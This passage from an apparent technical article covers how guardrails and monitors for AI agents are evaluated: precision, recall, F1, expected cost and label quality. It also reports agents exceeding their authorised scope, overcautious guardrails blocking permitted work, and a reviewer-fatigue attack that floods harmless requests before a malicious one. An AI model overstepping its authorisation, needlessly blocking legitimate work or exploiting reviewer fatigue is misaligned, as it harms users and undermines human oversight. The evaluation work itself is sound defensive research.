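| Misses | 40 | 10 |
| Precision | 100% | 67% |
| Recall | 20% | 80% |
| Accuracy | 96% | 97% |

The 60-block guardrail stops four times as many violations, but its accuracy is only one point higher.

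Accuracy counts a miss and a wrong block as equally bad. A guardrail with precision below 50% therefore always has lower accuracy than no guardrail at all, because it adds more wrong blocks than it removes misses. This can make a useful guardrail look worthless. Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeJudge*, tested LLM judges on 4,897 tool calls by agents doing security testing. Professional testers had labelled 7.7% of the calls as violations, mostly because they went beyond what the user had authorised. The published precision and recall are enough to work out the accuracy:

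| Judge | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (every call allowed) | – | 0% | 92.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59% | 40% | 93.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 53% | 86% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 94% | 88.0% |

Sonnet is the most accurate of the three judges, although it missed 60% of the violations. Opus missed only 6%, but its accuracy is four points lower than with no judge. The judges received different amounts of context. Opus received only the user's request and the proposed call, GLM-5.2 received the whole run so far, and Sonnet received the request, the earlier calls and summaries of their results.

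Accuracy can also hide a drop in recall, as it did for several models Zhao and colleagues tested when those models had to forecast further ahead.

### Accuracy and false positive rate do not fix recall

Some papers report accuracy together with the false positive rate. A reader might expect to be able to calculate recall from the two, but that also requires the base rate:

recall = (accuracy − (1 − base rate) × (1 − false positive rate)) / base rate

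In *SAFEPRED*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) compared four guardrails in this way, including their own, SafePred, which uses a language model to forecast an action's consequences. Each guardrail labelled every step as safe or unsafe in recorded runs from WASP, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks on web agents. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which classifies text according to a written policy, had the lowest false positive rate, 2.5%, and an accuracy of 89.4%.

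Chen and colleagues do not report what share of the steps were unsafe, and the implied recall depends heavily on it:

| Guardrail | Accuracy | False positive rate | Recall if 10% unsafe | If 20% unsafe | If 50% unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GuardAgent | 78.9% | 6.2% | impossible | 19% | 64% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89.4% | 2.5% | 17% | 57% | 81% |
| HarmonyGuard | 89.5% | 5.2% | 42% | 68% | 84% |
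| SafePred | 90.6% | 4.5% | 47% | 71% | 86% |

GuardAgent's figures rule out the 10% case. If only 10% of the steps had been unsafe, its false positive rate would have given it an accuracy of at least 84% even if it had caught nothing, and its reported accuracy is lower than that. Assuming that all four guardrails judged the same steps, at least about 16% of them must have been unsafe. That puts the recall of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b between 47% and 89%, a range too wide to be much use to a buyer. HarmonyGuard has almost the same accuracy, but if 20% of the steps were unsafe, it caught 11 percentage points more of the violations.

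### What F1 leaves out

F1 does not count harmless calls that the guardrail correctly allows, so they cannot inflate it the way they inflate accuracy. But very different guardrails can have the same F1. On the 1,000 calls, a guardrail that blocks 25 of the 50 violations and no harmless calls has 100% precision, 50% recall and an F1 of 67%. One that blocks all 50 violations and 50 harmless calls has 50% precision, 100% recall and the same F1.

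F1 implicitly sets how many extra wrong blocks offset one extra caught violation. If two guardrails tested on the same cases both have an F1 of *F*, the one that catches more violations makes (2 − *F*)/*F* extra wrong blocks for each extra violation it catches. At an F1 of 67%, that is about two extra wrong blocks.

Two of the configurations that Caldwell and colleagues tested had the same F1, 0.498. Sonnet, reading the whole run, caught 44% of the violations and wrongly blocked about 118 calls. GPT-5.4-mini, reading only the user's request and the proposed call, caught 87% and wrongly blocked about 608. GPT-5.4-mini thus caught about 162 more violations but wrongly blocked about 490 more calls, or about three for each extra violation caught. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the violations would have done, but F1 scores the two configurations equally.

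The number of extra wrong blocks that cancel out one extra catch in F1 also depends on how good the guardrail is. It is five at an F1 of 33% and only 1.2 at 90%, although a missed violation does the same harm in both cases. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves a related result: a classifier whose scores are accurate probabilities gets its highest F1 by flagging every case that scores at least half of that F1. If the best possible F1 is 80%, a guardrail tuned this way blocks actions that are at least 40% likely to be violations, whether they would delete a temporary file or a customer database. A threshold based on the harm from each type of error would be much lower for the database.

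### The F1 of blocking everything

A guardrail that blocks every action has a recall of 100%, and its precision equals the base rate, *b*. Putting these into the formula for F1 gives

F1 of blocking everything = 2*b* / (1 + *b*)

A guardrail that flags everything has an F1 of 2*b*/(1 + *b*), where *b* is the base rate of violations. That is 9.5% at a base rate of 5%, 33% at 20% and 89% at 80%. Lipton and colleagues proved that a classifier with no information can do no better. If it flags *c* of *n* cases at random, the expected number of correct flags is *cb* and the expected F1 is 2*cb*/(*bn* + *c*). This rises with *c*, so flagging everything gives the highest expected F1.

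Many guardrail benchmarks contain about as many violations as harmless cases, which makes this baseline high. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, 72 of the 152 runs broke a rule, so blocking everything would have had an F1 of 64%, higher than AgentSpec's 57.6% and Progent's 50.3%. *SafetyDrift* (2026) tested monitors on 38 runs with violations and 34 without, where blocking everything gives an F1 of 69%. An LLM judge that saw each step without its context detected 52.6% of the violating runs and flagged 38.2% of the safe ones, for an F1 of about 56%.

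Blocking everything is still not a better choice than AgentSpec, because an agent that can't act commits no violations but also does no useful work. Blocking everything would have stopped all 80 harmless runs in Li and colleagues' test, whereas AgentSpec flagged 12. F1 doesn't count the 68 harmless runs that AgentSpec let through.

Zhao and colleagues tried something close to this by reversing a guardrail's forecasts, so that it blocked what it had predicted to be safe and allowed what it had predicted to be risky. The agent's safety score rose from 85.1 to 90.1 out of 100, while its task-completion score fell from 82.4 to 13.7.

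An F1 below the baseline is still a reason to check the false positive rate. AgentSpec flagged 47% of violating runs and 15% of harmless ones, so it clearly distinguished between them. Progent flagged 56% and 59%, which is no better than flagging runs at random.

### F-beta, macro-F1 and balanced error

F-beta is a version of F1 that lets the evaluator give more weight to one kind of error:

F-beta = (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP)

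With β = 1, F-beta is F1. With β = 2, called F2, each miss weighs four times as much as a wrong block. Of the two guardrails that tied at 67%, the one that blocks 25 of the 50 violations and no harmless calls has an F2 of 56%, and the one that blocks all 50 violations and 50 harmless calls has an F2 of 83%. F-beta still doesn't count harmless calls that the guardrail correctly allows, and weighting misses more heavily also raises the score of a guardrail that blocks everything.

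Macro-F1 is the average of the ordinary F1, which treats violations as the positive class, and a second F1 that treats safe actions as the positive class, so it also counts correct passes. But when violations are rare, the safe-action F1 is close to 100% for almost any guardrail that seldom blocks. It is 98% for both the 10-block and the 60-block guardrail, so nearly all of the difference between their macro-F1 scores, 66% and 86%, comes from the ordinary F1.

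Balanced error is the average of the miss rate and the false positive rate. Some papers instead report balanced accuracy, which is one minus balanced error. A guardrail that blocks everything and one that blocks nothing both have a balanced error of 50%, whatever the base rate.

Li and colleagues' counts give these scores:

| System | F1 | F2 | Macro-F1 | Balanced error (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
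| LLM judge | 77% | 70% | 80% | 20% |
| AgentSpec | 58% | 51% | 65% | 34% |
| Progent | 50% | 53% | 48% | 52% |
| Block everything | 64% | 82% | 32% | 50% |
| Block nothing | 0% | 0% | 34% | 50% |

Blocking everything beats even the LLM judge on F2, although the judge flagged only 5 of the 80 harmless runs. On macro-F1 and balanced error, blocking everything does much worse than the judge and AgentSpec.

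Balanced error also implies how many wrong blocks are as bad as one miss. Li and colleagues describe it as treating a missed violation and a blocked legitimate run as equally bad. That is nearly true of their test, which had 72 violating runs and 80 harmless ones. In the 1,000-call example, one miss raises the miss rate by 2 percentage points, and 19 wrong blocks raise the false positive rate by the same amount. Balanced error would therefore count one miss as much as 19 wrong blocks, only because there are 19 harmless calls for every violation.

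Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that balanced accuracy is the right way to choose an LLM judge. They compare two judges on 1,000 cases, 83 of them violations:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misses | 20 | 36 |
| Wrong flags | 133 | 69 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 90% |
| F1 | 45% | 47% |
| Macro-F1 | 68% | 71% |
| Balanced accuracy | 81% | 75% |

Judge A catches 16 more violations but makes 64 more wrong flags, or four for each extra catch. An extra catch offsets one wrong flag under accuracy, about three under F1 and 11 under balanced accuracy, so judge A scores higher only on balanced accuracy.

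Collot and colleagues want judges that can measure how often different models misbehave. Their argument is sound for that purpose. The difference a judge measures between two models is the true difference multiplied by (recall minus the false positive rate), so the judge with the highest balanced accuracy shrinks it least. But a guardrail has a different job, and it doesn't follow from their argument that a missed violation in a particular company is as bad as 11 wrong blocks.

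Balanced accuracy is low for monitors that flag almost everything. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) tested models that look for errors in another model's reasoning. One flagged 94.5% of the reasoning it checked. Its 97% recall would have ranked it first by recall, but its balanced accuracy was only 52.5%. The same study also shows that balanced accuracy can be high when a monitor misses important errors. A simple rule that flagged reasoning only when the final answer was wrong reached 88.8%, yet it caught none of the study's most important cases, in which faulty reasoning had led to a right answer. A guardrail can likewise have high balanced accuracy while missing every violation of one important kind.

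### What each kind of error costs

One argument for putting precision first is that wrong blocks stop legitimate work, and a user who meets enough of them may switch the guardrail off. Caldwell and colleagues also warn that when blocks go to a person for approval, too many false alarms lead people to approve requests without reading them.

Several studies have found that overcautious guardrails make agents less useful. In *EMBGuard* (2026), which covers agents that plan physical tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest recall (88.5%) but much lower precision. Models that flagged risk too readily made the agents' planning worse. *ToolSafe* found that several guardrails flagged harmless calls just because a prompt injection had appeared earlier in the run.

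A guardrail can make an agent complete fewer tasks without making it safer. Chen and colleagues ran an agent on 44 computer tasks in which careless actions could cause damage later. Without a guardrail, it followed the safety policy in 41 tasks and completed 10. With HarmonyGuard, it still followed the policy in 41 but completed only 3.

How much a block hurts task completion also depends on what happens afterward. SafePred explains the predicted risk to the agent and suggests another way to do the task. Across all the tasks Chen and colleagues took from the same benchmark, policy compliance rose from 87% to 99% with SafePred, and task completion from 22% to 35%.

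The case for putting recall first is that some actions cannot be undone. A person can reverse a wrong block by approving the call, but nobody can take back a confidential file once an agent has sent it to a stranger. In security testing, one call to a forbidden system can disrupt a client's business, and Caldwell and colleagues point out that the client bears the consequences. This weakens the argument from user annoyance, because the person who wants to switch the guardrail off is often not the person a missed violation would hurt.

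### Calculating the expected cost

Both arguments are right in some deployments. An operator can choose between them by estimating what each error costs and adding up:

expected cost = misses × cost of a miss + wrong blocks × cost of a wrong block

To compare guardrails, the operator needs to know only how harmful a miss is relative to a wrong block. The 60-block guardrail makes 20 more wrong blocks than the 10-block one and 30 fewer misses, so it does less harm overall whenever a miss is more than two-thirds as harmful as a wrong block, which is true in almost any deployment. The 10-block guardrail's perfect precision is therefore a poor reason to choose it.

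Choosing between the judges in *ScopeJudge* is harder. The table gives their errors per 1,000 calls and their expected loss if a miss is 1, 5, 50 or 500 times as bad as a wrong block. The lowest loss in each column is in bold.

| Judge | Misses | Wrong blocks | Ratio 1 | Ratio 5 | Ratio 50 | Ratio 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (every call allowed) | 77 | 0 | 77 | 385 | 3,850 | 38,500 |
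| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46 | 21 | **67** | 251 | 2,320 | 23,006 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 59 | 70 | **112** | 590 | 5,372 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 | 115 | 120 | 138 | **339** | 2,348 |
| Block everything | 0 | 923 | 923 | 923 | 923 | **923** |

Opus does less harm overall than GLM-5.2 once a miss is more than about nine times as harmful as a wrong block. To choose between them, an operator only needs to judge whether the ratio is above or below nine. Above about 180, blocking every call does the least harm. None of these judges is then good enough for the agent to work unattended, and a person should approve each call or do the task instead.

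The same reasoning gives a threshold for blocking a single action. If a miss does *r* times as much harm as a wrong block, blocking does less harm on average whenever the probability that the action is a violation is above 1/(1 + *r*). If *r* is 50, the threshold is about 2%.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) used unequal penalties for errors to evaluate a guard on 125 actions by coding agents. Turan labelled 42 of the actions as safe, 52 as needing a person's approval and 31 as needing to be blocked. The guard gave each action a risk score and sent those above a threshold to a person. The penalty was 1 for a false alarm, 5 for letting through an action that needed approval and 50 for letting through one that should have been blocked. The policy with the lowest penalty sent almost every action to a person.

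The costs Turan assigns largely determine that result. Sending all 125 actions to a person costs 73, because Turan charges 1 for reviewing each of the 42 safe actions and each of the 31 actions to block. Letting through one of those 31 adds 49, more than the 42 the guard could save by clearing every safe action. If the worst miss cost 10 instead of 50, it would add only 9, and clearing ten safe actions would make up for it. Turan acknowledges that a less extreme ratio would change the outcome.

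The mix of actions also matters. Turan deliberately chose hard cases, and two-thirds of the set needed approval or blocking. In the 1,000-call example, only 5% of the calls are violations. At a ratio of 50, blocking everything would give a weighted error total of 950, compared with 520 for the guardrail that blocks 60 calls.

These sums assume that every wrong block does equal harm, which is doubtful when a tired person reviews them. Turan simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first 25 reviews and then becomes less reliable with each one. When the guard sent every action to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent 64% of actions. An attacker could exploit this fatigue by submitting harmless requests before a malicious one. Against a guard that sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless requests gave the malicious one a 40%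 chance of approval. Against a guard that sent 26%, the attack began to work only after about 100 harmless requests.

Turan assumed how quickly the reviewer tires rather than measuring it in people, so the percentages mean little. But if reviewers do tire, wrong blocks eventually cause misses, so even an operator who cares only about recall has a reason to limit wrong blocks.

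## Who decides what counts as a violation?

All the figures so far depend on reference labels, and different labels can give very different figures for the same blocks. For the guardrail that blocked 10 of 1,000 calls, an evaluator who counts only calls that destroy or leak data might find 12 violations, 8 of them blocked. Another evaluator, who counts everything the user did not ask for, might find 200 violations, including all 10 blocked calls.

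| What the labels count | Violations | Of these, blocked | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Destroyed or leaked data only | 12 | 8 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| The original labels | 50 | 10 | 100% | 20% | 33% |
| Anything the user did not ask for | 200 | 10 | 100% | 5% | 10% |

The guardrail's developer could truthfully advertise a recall of 67%, and a critic could truthfully put it at 5%.

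Broadening a definition in this way never lowers precision, because a block that was right under the narrow definition is still right under the broad one. Recall can rise or fall, because the new recall is the average of the old recall and the share of added violations that were blocked, weighted by the number of violations in each group. The second row adds 38 violations to the first, and the guardrail blocked only 2 of them, so recall drops from 67% to 20%. It blocked none of the next 150. Guardrails tend to catch blatant violations more often than marginal ones, so broader labels usually raise precision and lower recall.

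Either definition can be reasonable. A programmer whose agent works in a scratch folder may care only about lasting damage, while a bank may want to stop every action that nobody requested. But evaluators often settle the definition indirectly, by choosing where their labels come from.

### The guardrail's own policy

A guardrail gets perfect recall almost automatically if the evaluators use its own rules as the reference. The main tests in *LEANGUARD* are an example. They use τ²-bench, in which agents handle customer-service requests for a shop, an airline and a phone company. The researchers counted violations by replaying the calls that the agents had carried out through LEANGUARD's rules. By this measure, 2.0% of the 1,390 runs without a guardrail contained a violation, compared with 1.6% under the guardrail from *ToolSafe*, 2.6% under Progent and 0.0% under LEANGUARD.

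LEANGUARD's count of zero violations "holds by construction", according to the paper's appendix. LEANGUARD carries out only the calls that pass its rules, so replaying them through the same rules can't find a violation. The replay is still a useful test of the software because it would have exposed any call that slipped past the check, but it can't reveal a missing rule. The replay is also a hard test for the other two guardrails, which the researchers scored against rules written for LEANGUARD.

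As a second reference, the researchers had a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, read the runs and look for breaches of the benchmark's written policy, which includes requirements that the Lean rules leave out. This judge flagged 131 of the 1,346 runs without a guardrail (9.7%) and 88 of the 1,349 runs with the version of LEANGUARD that explains each block to the agent (6.5%). All 88 were flagged for calls that LEANGUARD had allowed. By the judge's count, the guardrail reduced the share of violating runs by about a third.

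The judge was not always right either. Across both versions of LEANGUARD, it objected to 182 calls:

| What the judge objected to | Calls |
| --- | --- |
| Matters on which LEANGUARD had a rule and found no breach | 108 |
| Matters on which LEANGUARD had no rule | 69 |
| Calls that only read data | 5 |

In some of the 108, LEANGUARD had information that the judge could not see. For example, it allowed 18 requests to switch on roaming because the phone company's system showed that the customer's line was abroad. In others, LEANGUARD relied on a faulty record of what the customer had confirmed. A separate model simulated the confirmation screen and sometimes made mistakes, such as dropping the customer's limit on a payment. The 69 include transfers to a human agent, which the benchmark's policy restricts, but also some conduct that the policy does not regulate. The true violation rate is therefore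 uncertain but above zero.

Measuring a guardrail against its own policy also inflates its precision. Of the 1,702 calls that LEANGUARD stopped on τ²-bench, it stopped 164 only because of two rules stricter than the benchmark's policy, and another 72 because of a software fault. If the benchmark's policy allows those 236 calls, LEANGUARD's precision against that policy is at most 86%.

The difference is larger on DTap, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, where the researchers gave agents permission to read data but not to change it. In six of the seven subject areas, LEANGUARD would have stopped a call in 2,596 of 3,577 runs under attack and in 1,419 of 1,862 ordinary runs. Every one of those stops was correct under its own policy. If every attacked run instead counts as a violation and every ordinary run as harmless, precision is 65%, recall is 73% and the false positive rate is 76%,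 so ordinary runs triggered the guardrail at a slightly higher rate than attacked ones.

The second set of labels is somewhat unfair to LEANGUARD, because many ordinary tasks needed a data change that the agent had no permission to make, and some agents under attack may have ignored the attacker. But a precision of 100% would badly mislead an operator who wants the ordinary tasks done.

### A condition that stands in for harm

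Harm can be hard to detect, so an evaluator may label something simpler that often accompanies it. For example, the evaluator might label whether the data changed after an agent read it and before the agent acted on it. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested how well such changes predict that an action has become unsafe.

In one scenario, an agent reads that a data snapshot has passed validation and proposes to put it into service. Before the action takes effect, another program changes the snapshot's record. The action is now wrong if the change marks the validation as failed, but as safe as before if the change only adds a note for auditors. Both changes give the record a new version number, so a guardrail that checks only the version number can't distinguish them.

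The researchers built matched pairs like this for sixteen operations on a real database and tested several guardrails on the same 3,520 trials. In 1,600 trials a change made the action unsafe, in another 1,600 something changed but the action stayed safe, and in the remaining 320 nothing changed. The strictest guardrail blocked an action if anything in the system had changed. A second blocked it if the relevant record's version number had changed. A third ignored versions and rechecked whether the conditions that made the action safe still held. None of the three let an unsafe action through, but they differed greatly in how many safe ones they blocked.

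The published rates are enough to work out precision and recall for two kinds of label:

| Guardrail blocks if | Blocks | Precision and recall, labels count unsafe actions | Precision and recall, labels count any change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anything has changed | 3,200 | 50%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| The record's version has changed | 2,880 | 56%, 100% | 100%, 90% |
| A safety condition no longer holds | 1,600 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 50% |

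The guardrail that checks the safety conditions is perfect under the first kind of label and has the lowest recall under the second. An evaluator who labelled every change as a violation would therefore rank the three in the wrong order. (The paper uses "guard precision" for a different idea, namely that a guardrail lets no unsafe action through and blocks no safe one.)

The perfect score in the last row has a weakness similar to LEANGUARD's zero. Zheng and colleagues wrote a separate program to decide which actions had been unsafe, but for the sixteen operations it checks the same conditions as the guardrail. Its agreement with the declared safety conditions on every trial shows that the team implemented one list consistently in two places, but it is no evidence that the list is complete.

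The team tested completeness separately by adding five hazards that the list did not cover. In one, the agent deletes a file just after another job has started to depend on it. The guardrail with the safety conditions let the unsafe action through in all 100 trials. The two cruder guardrails stopped three of the five hazards, because in those three the change also altered the record. A crude condition can catch hazards that nobody thought to list, but it also wrongly blocks many actions.

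A crude condition also needs trustworthy evidence. The researchers replayed 3,456 actions proposed by three small language models and tried a guardrail that took the version number from the agent's proposal instead of the system's record. Recall fell to about 88% because the models sometimes wrote a wrong number that happened to match the record after it had changed. The same check using the system's number caught every unsafe action.

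### Human annotators

People can judge context that a rule leaves out, but they disagree with one another, and how much they disagree depends on the question. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ATBench*, built a benchmark of 1,000 synthetic runs, about half of them unsafe. Each unsafe run has three further labels, for where the risk came from, what the agent did wrong and what harm followed. Three graduate students with a background in agent safety labelled 50 of the unsafe runs independently, and the researchers compared their answers with the benchmark's final labels:

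| Question | Average match | Range across the three annotators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where did the risk come from? | 84.7% | 82% to 86% |
| What did the agent do wrong? | 67.3% | 60% to 72% |
| What harm followed? | 84.7% | 80% to 88% |

These figures matter when a paper breaks recall down by type of violation. They don't measure agreement on whether a run was unsafe, since all 50 were. The second question has 14 possible answers, some close in meaning, such as bad planning and skipping a required step. A model that reproduced one annotator's answers exactly would score only 60% to 72% on this question. The best model in the study scored 16.5%, so annotator disagreement probably doesn't explain most of its errors, but small differences between categories mean little.

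The simple safe-or-unsafe label seems far more stable. Before release, five members of the research team audited all 1,000 runs, with two people reviewing each one. They changed the safe-or-unsafe label in 5 runs and made 165 corrections to the more detailed labels, spread over 129 unsafe runs. The figure of 5 probably understates how often people would disagree, because the reviewers were checking existing labels, and it is easier to accept a label than to choose the same one independently. The software that generated the runs had also planned each one to be safe or unsafe, so there were probably fewer borderline cases than in real work.

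When violations are rare, even a low rate of annotator error can badly distort measured recall. Suppose a perfect guardrail blocks exactly the 50 violations in the 1,000-call example, and an annotator gets 2% of the labels wrong. The annotator marks one of the 50 violations as harmless and 19 of the 950 harmless calls as violations. Of the 68 calls now labeled as violations, the guardrail blocked 49. Its measured precision is still 98%, but its measured recall is 72%. On a test set with 500 violations and 500 harmless calls, the same error rate would give a measured recall of 98%. Evaluators therefore need much more accurate labels for realistic traffic than for a balanced benchmark, and it would help to have a second person check every apparent miss.

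### LLM judges

A language model can label thousands of cases for less than a person would charge to label a few dozen, but its accuracy varies a good deal with the subject. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied whether office assistants become less safe as they store memories of earlier tasks. In a typical failure, an assistant puts one patient's details into a reply to another patient. Claude Sonnet 3.5 judged whether each response was unsafe. As a check, a human annotator labelled 855 pairs of responses, each with one response written with access to memory and one without.

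Among the responses written with memory, the annotator considered 177 unsafe, and the judge caught 175 of them. It also flagged 112 responses that the annotator considered safe. That gives the judge a recall of 99% and a precision of 61%, but its precision was very different in the three settings:

| Setting | Pairs checked | Judge's precision | Judge's recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical practice (synthetic messages) | 417 | 67% | 100% |
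| University registrar (synthetic messages) | 252 | 47% | 96% |
| Enron (real company emails) | 186 | 90% | 100% |

A perfect guardrail would block exactly the 177 responses that the annotator considered unsafe. If an evaluator scored it against this judge's labels, its precision would be 99%, because the judge labeled 175 of those responses as violations. But the judge labeled 287 responses as violations in total, so the guardrail's recall would appear to be 61%. A perfect guardrail's measured precision and recall equal the judge's recall and precision, respectively. On the registrar's messages, a perfect guardrail would seem to miss more than half of the violations.

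A faulty judge can also inflate a guardrail's scores. If the guardrail ran on the same model as the judge, with a similar prompt, it might repeat the judge's verdicts exactly. Its measured precision and recall would then both be 100%, even though 39% of its blocks were wrong. Very good results are therefore suspect when the guardrail and the judge use the same model.

The researchers sorted 159 disagreements between the judge and the annotator by cause. In 78, the judge treated ordinary office work as a violation. In 31, it cited information that was not in the response, and in 26, it mistook people's own information for someone else's. For example, a student asked whether he was on course to graduate, the assistant told him, and the judge labeled this a breach of confidentiality. A guardrail that correctly allowed that reply would be scored as missing a violation.

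Faulty labels can still support a comparison if the errors affect both sides equally. Al-Tawaha and colleagues rely on this argument when they conclude that violations become more frequent as memory grows. They reason that the judge's mistakes do not depend on how much the assistant remembers, and therefore raise the measured violation rate by the same amount at every memory size. This is plausible, but the audit does not test it and gives some reason to doubt it. The judge wrongly flagged 4.5% of the safe responses written without memory and 16.5% of those written with it. Access to memory raised the share of unsafe responses by 20 percentage points in the judge's labels (from 13% to 34%) and by 11 points in the annotator's (from 10% to 21%). Both sets of labels show that memory made the assistants less safe, but the effect is nearly twice as large in the judge's.

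The same study proposes a monitor that warns of a violation before the assistant replies, so that software can remove the risky memory first. On the registrar's messages, its reported recall is 98.4% and its reported F1 is 57.3%, which implies a precision of about 40%. The labels for this test mark violations caused by memory, and in the audit only 29% of the registrar cases with that label were genuine. If the audited cases are typical, only about 12 of every 100 warnings are for genuine violations. The labeling errors affect recall much less. The annotator found no genuine case without the label, so even if every case the monitor missed was genuine, its recall would still be about 94%.

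### Labels that a model proposes and people check

Many teams now let a model propose the labels and ask people to approve them. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) did this for a test of guardrails that enforce company policies. Claude Sonnet 5 proposed both the agent's calls and a label for each case. A separate program, the verifier, compared the calls with coded versions of the rules, such as a $500 limit on transfers. One person then reviewed each of Sonnet's labels. The team kept a case only if the verifier returned a definite result and the reviewer approved the label. This filtering, together with balancing the two classes, reduced the set from 2,160 runs to 1,374.

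To check the result, a reviewer labelled 100 of the remaining runs without seeing the existing labels, and agreed with 98 of those labels. The other two runs were labelled as violations in the reference, but the reviewer considered them harmless. This result is compatible with a true agreement rate between about 93% and 99%.

High agreement is unsurprising, because the team had already discarded every case in which the first human check rejected Sonnet's label, along with the cases that the verifier could not decide. The remaining cases were clear ones, and people usually agree about those. The result is therefore weak evidence of how accurate Sonnet's labels would be on the runs that a company's agents produce.

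Agreement also does not show that the labels are independent of the model. Sonnet wrote both the calls and the labels, so the test contains only the kinds of violation that Sonnet committed as the agent. If Sonnet reads an ambiguous rule in the most obvious way, a human reviewer may well read it the same way, and both readings may differ from what the company that wrote the rule meant. According to the paper, its checks do not establish independence from Sonnet 5.

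The training data, which had no such human review, gives a better idea of how the two automatic sources differ. It contains 3,311 cases. The verifier could not decide 275 of them, and on the rest it compared with Sonnet as follows:

| | Sonnet: violation | Sonnet: harmless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Verifier: violation** | 915 | 180 |
| **Verifier: harmless** | 11 | 1,930 |

The verifier and Sonnet agree on 94% of these cases. In nearly all the others, the verifier finds a violation and Sonnet does not. If the verifier is the reference, Sonnet finds violations with 99% precision and 84% recall. If Sonnet is the reference, the verifier has 84% precision and 99% recall. The choice of reference therefore determines whether Sonnet appears to miss violations or the verifier appears to flag too many, and the team has not settled all of the disagreements.

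Shang and colleagues also trained one guardrail on Sonnet's labels and another on the verifier's. On the larger of their two test sets, the Sonnet-trained guardrail let a violation through in 8.2% of violating runs and wrongly blocked something in 7.5% of harmless ones, compared with 11.4% and 6.5% for the verifier-trained guardrail. Sonnet also produced the test labels, which humans approved, so the comparison may favour the guardrail trained on Sonnet's labels. The two guardrails also trained on different examples, so it is harder to tell how much of the gap the labels caused.

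### Cases in the middle

Some actions are neither clearly harmless nor clearly violations, but an evaluator who needs a yes-or-no label has to count them as one or the other. The benchmark in *ToolSafe* labels potentially unsafe tool calls "controversial", a class between safe and unsafe. In the part where users openly ask for something malicious, 206 of the 731 calls are safe, 315 are controversial and 210 are unsafe. The paper's strict scoring counts controversial calls as unsafe, which makes 72% of these calls violations. Counting the controversial calls as safe would lower that share to 29%.

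GPT-4o's recall of 96% on these calls, mentioned earlier, comes from the strict scoring. The published figures imply that it flagged 666 of the 731 calls and missed 20 of the 525 that count as violations. They do not show how many of those 20 were controversial, but they limit what its scores would be if the same 666 flags met different labels:

| Controversial calls count as | Precision | Recall |
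| --- | --- | --- |
| Violations (strict scoring) | 76% | 96% |
| Nothing (left out) | 54% to 57% | 90% to 100% |
| Harmless | 29% to 32% | 90% to 100% |

Precision falls by more than half, but recall hardly changes because GPT-4o flagged almost everything. It flagged 161 of the 206 plainly safe calls, even though it looks like a fairly careful judge under strict scoring.

A working guardrail has to decide what to do when people can't agree whether a call is a violation, even if an evaluation leaves such calls out. It may be most practical for the guardrail to ask the user. An evaluation can count these calls separately and report how often the guardrail asked.

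The guardrail's own verdicts can also include a middle category. The guardrails that Shang and colleagues trained can answer "verify" instead of "block". In the main results, "verify" does not stop a call, and the best guardrail stops 92% of the violating runs in time on the larger test set, with a precision of 92%. If "verify" also stops the call, it stops 97% of them, with a precision of 89%. Which pair of figures applies depends on whether someone verifies the call before it takes effect, and the researchers did not test that step.

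### Finding mistakes in the labels

Errors in handling labels can distort results more than errors of judgment. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 calls come from a file in which the code 1 means "safe", while in all the other files it means "violation". If 5 of those 100 calls are really violations, the merged labels mark those 5 as safe and the other 95 as violations, which raises the number of labeled violations from 50 to 140. If the guardrail blocked one of the 5, only nine of its ten blocks now count as correct. Its measured precision drops from 100% to 90% and its recall from 20% to 6%. Both figures are plausible, so they don't reveal the bug.

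Reading the cases where the guardrail and the labels disagree would quickly expose this error, since most of the supposed misses would be routine calls from one file. It would also show where the labels are narrower than the task. When a guardrail blocks a call for a good reason that the labels don't cover, the evaluation counts the block as wrong, and only someone who reads the case will notice that the block was correct.

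The evaluator must then apply the wider definition to every case, including the calls that the guardrail allowed. A team that reviews only its guardrail's apparent false alarms will nearly always improve its own results. In the first table of this section, the narrow labels count two of the ten blocks as wrong. If a reviewer decides that both were violations after all and corrects only those labels, precision rises to 100% and recall to 71%, because the guardrail has now blocked 10 of 14 violations. But under the same wider definition, another 36 allowed calls are also violations, so recall is 20%.

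### What to disclose about labels

A report on a guardrail should give the definition of a violation that its labellers used, along with a few borderline cases and how the labellers decided them. It should state who or what applied the definition and what information they had. The judge in *LEANGUARD* had no information showing that a phone line was abroad, and a reader who didn't know this would mistake its objections for violations. The report should also state whether the guardrail and the labels share a policy, a model or an author.

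The report should give the number of cases the team discarded as unclear and any decisions the guardrail made on them. If the labels include a middle class between violation and non-violation, its size matters as much as the rule for scoring it.

A single agreement rate is a poor summary of label quality because, like accuracy, it depends mostly on the harmless cases when violations are rare. In the audit by Al-Tawaha and colleagues, the judge's labels for violations caused by memory matched the annotator's in 90.6% of cases, but half of the cases the judge labelled as violations were not genuine. The researchers published all four counts of right and wrong labels for the two classes, which made it possible to work out how a perfect guardrail would score. Where people could reasonably disagree about the definition of a violation, a team can also publish results under two versions of it. This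 takes little extra work because the guardrail's decisions stay the same and only the labels change.

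## Which cases are in the denominator?

Even when everyone accepts the labels, a recall of 80% can mean either that a guardrail blocked 80% of the harmful calls or that it stepped in at some point during 80% of the harmful runs. Evaluators also differ on whether a warning counts as a block and on which cases they leave out.

### Calls and runs

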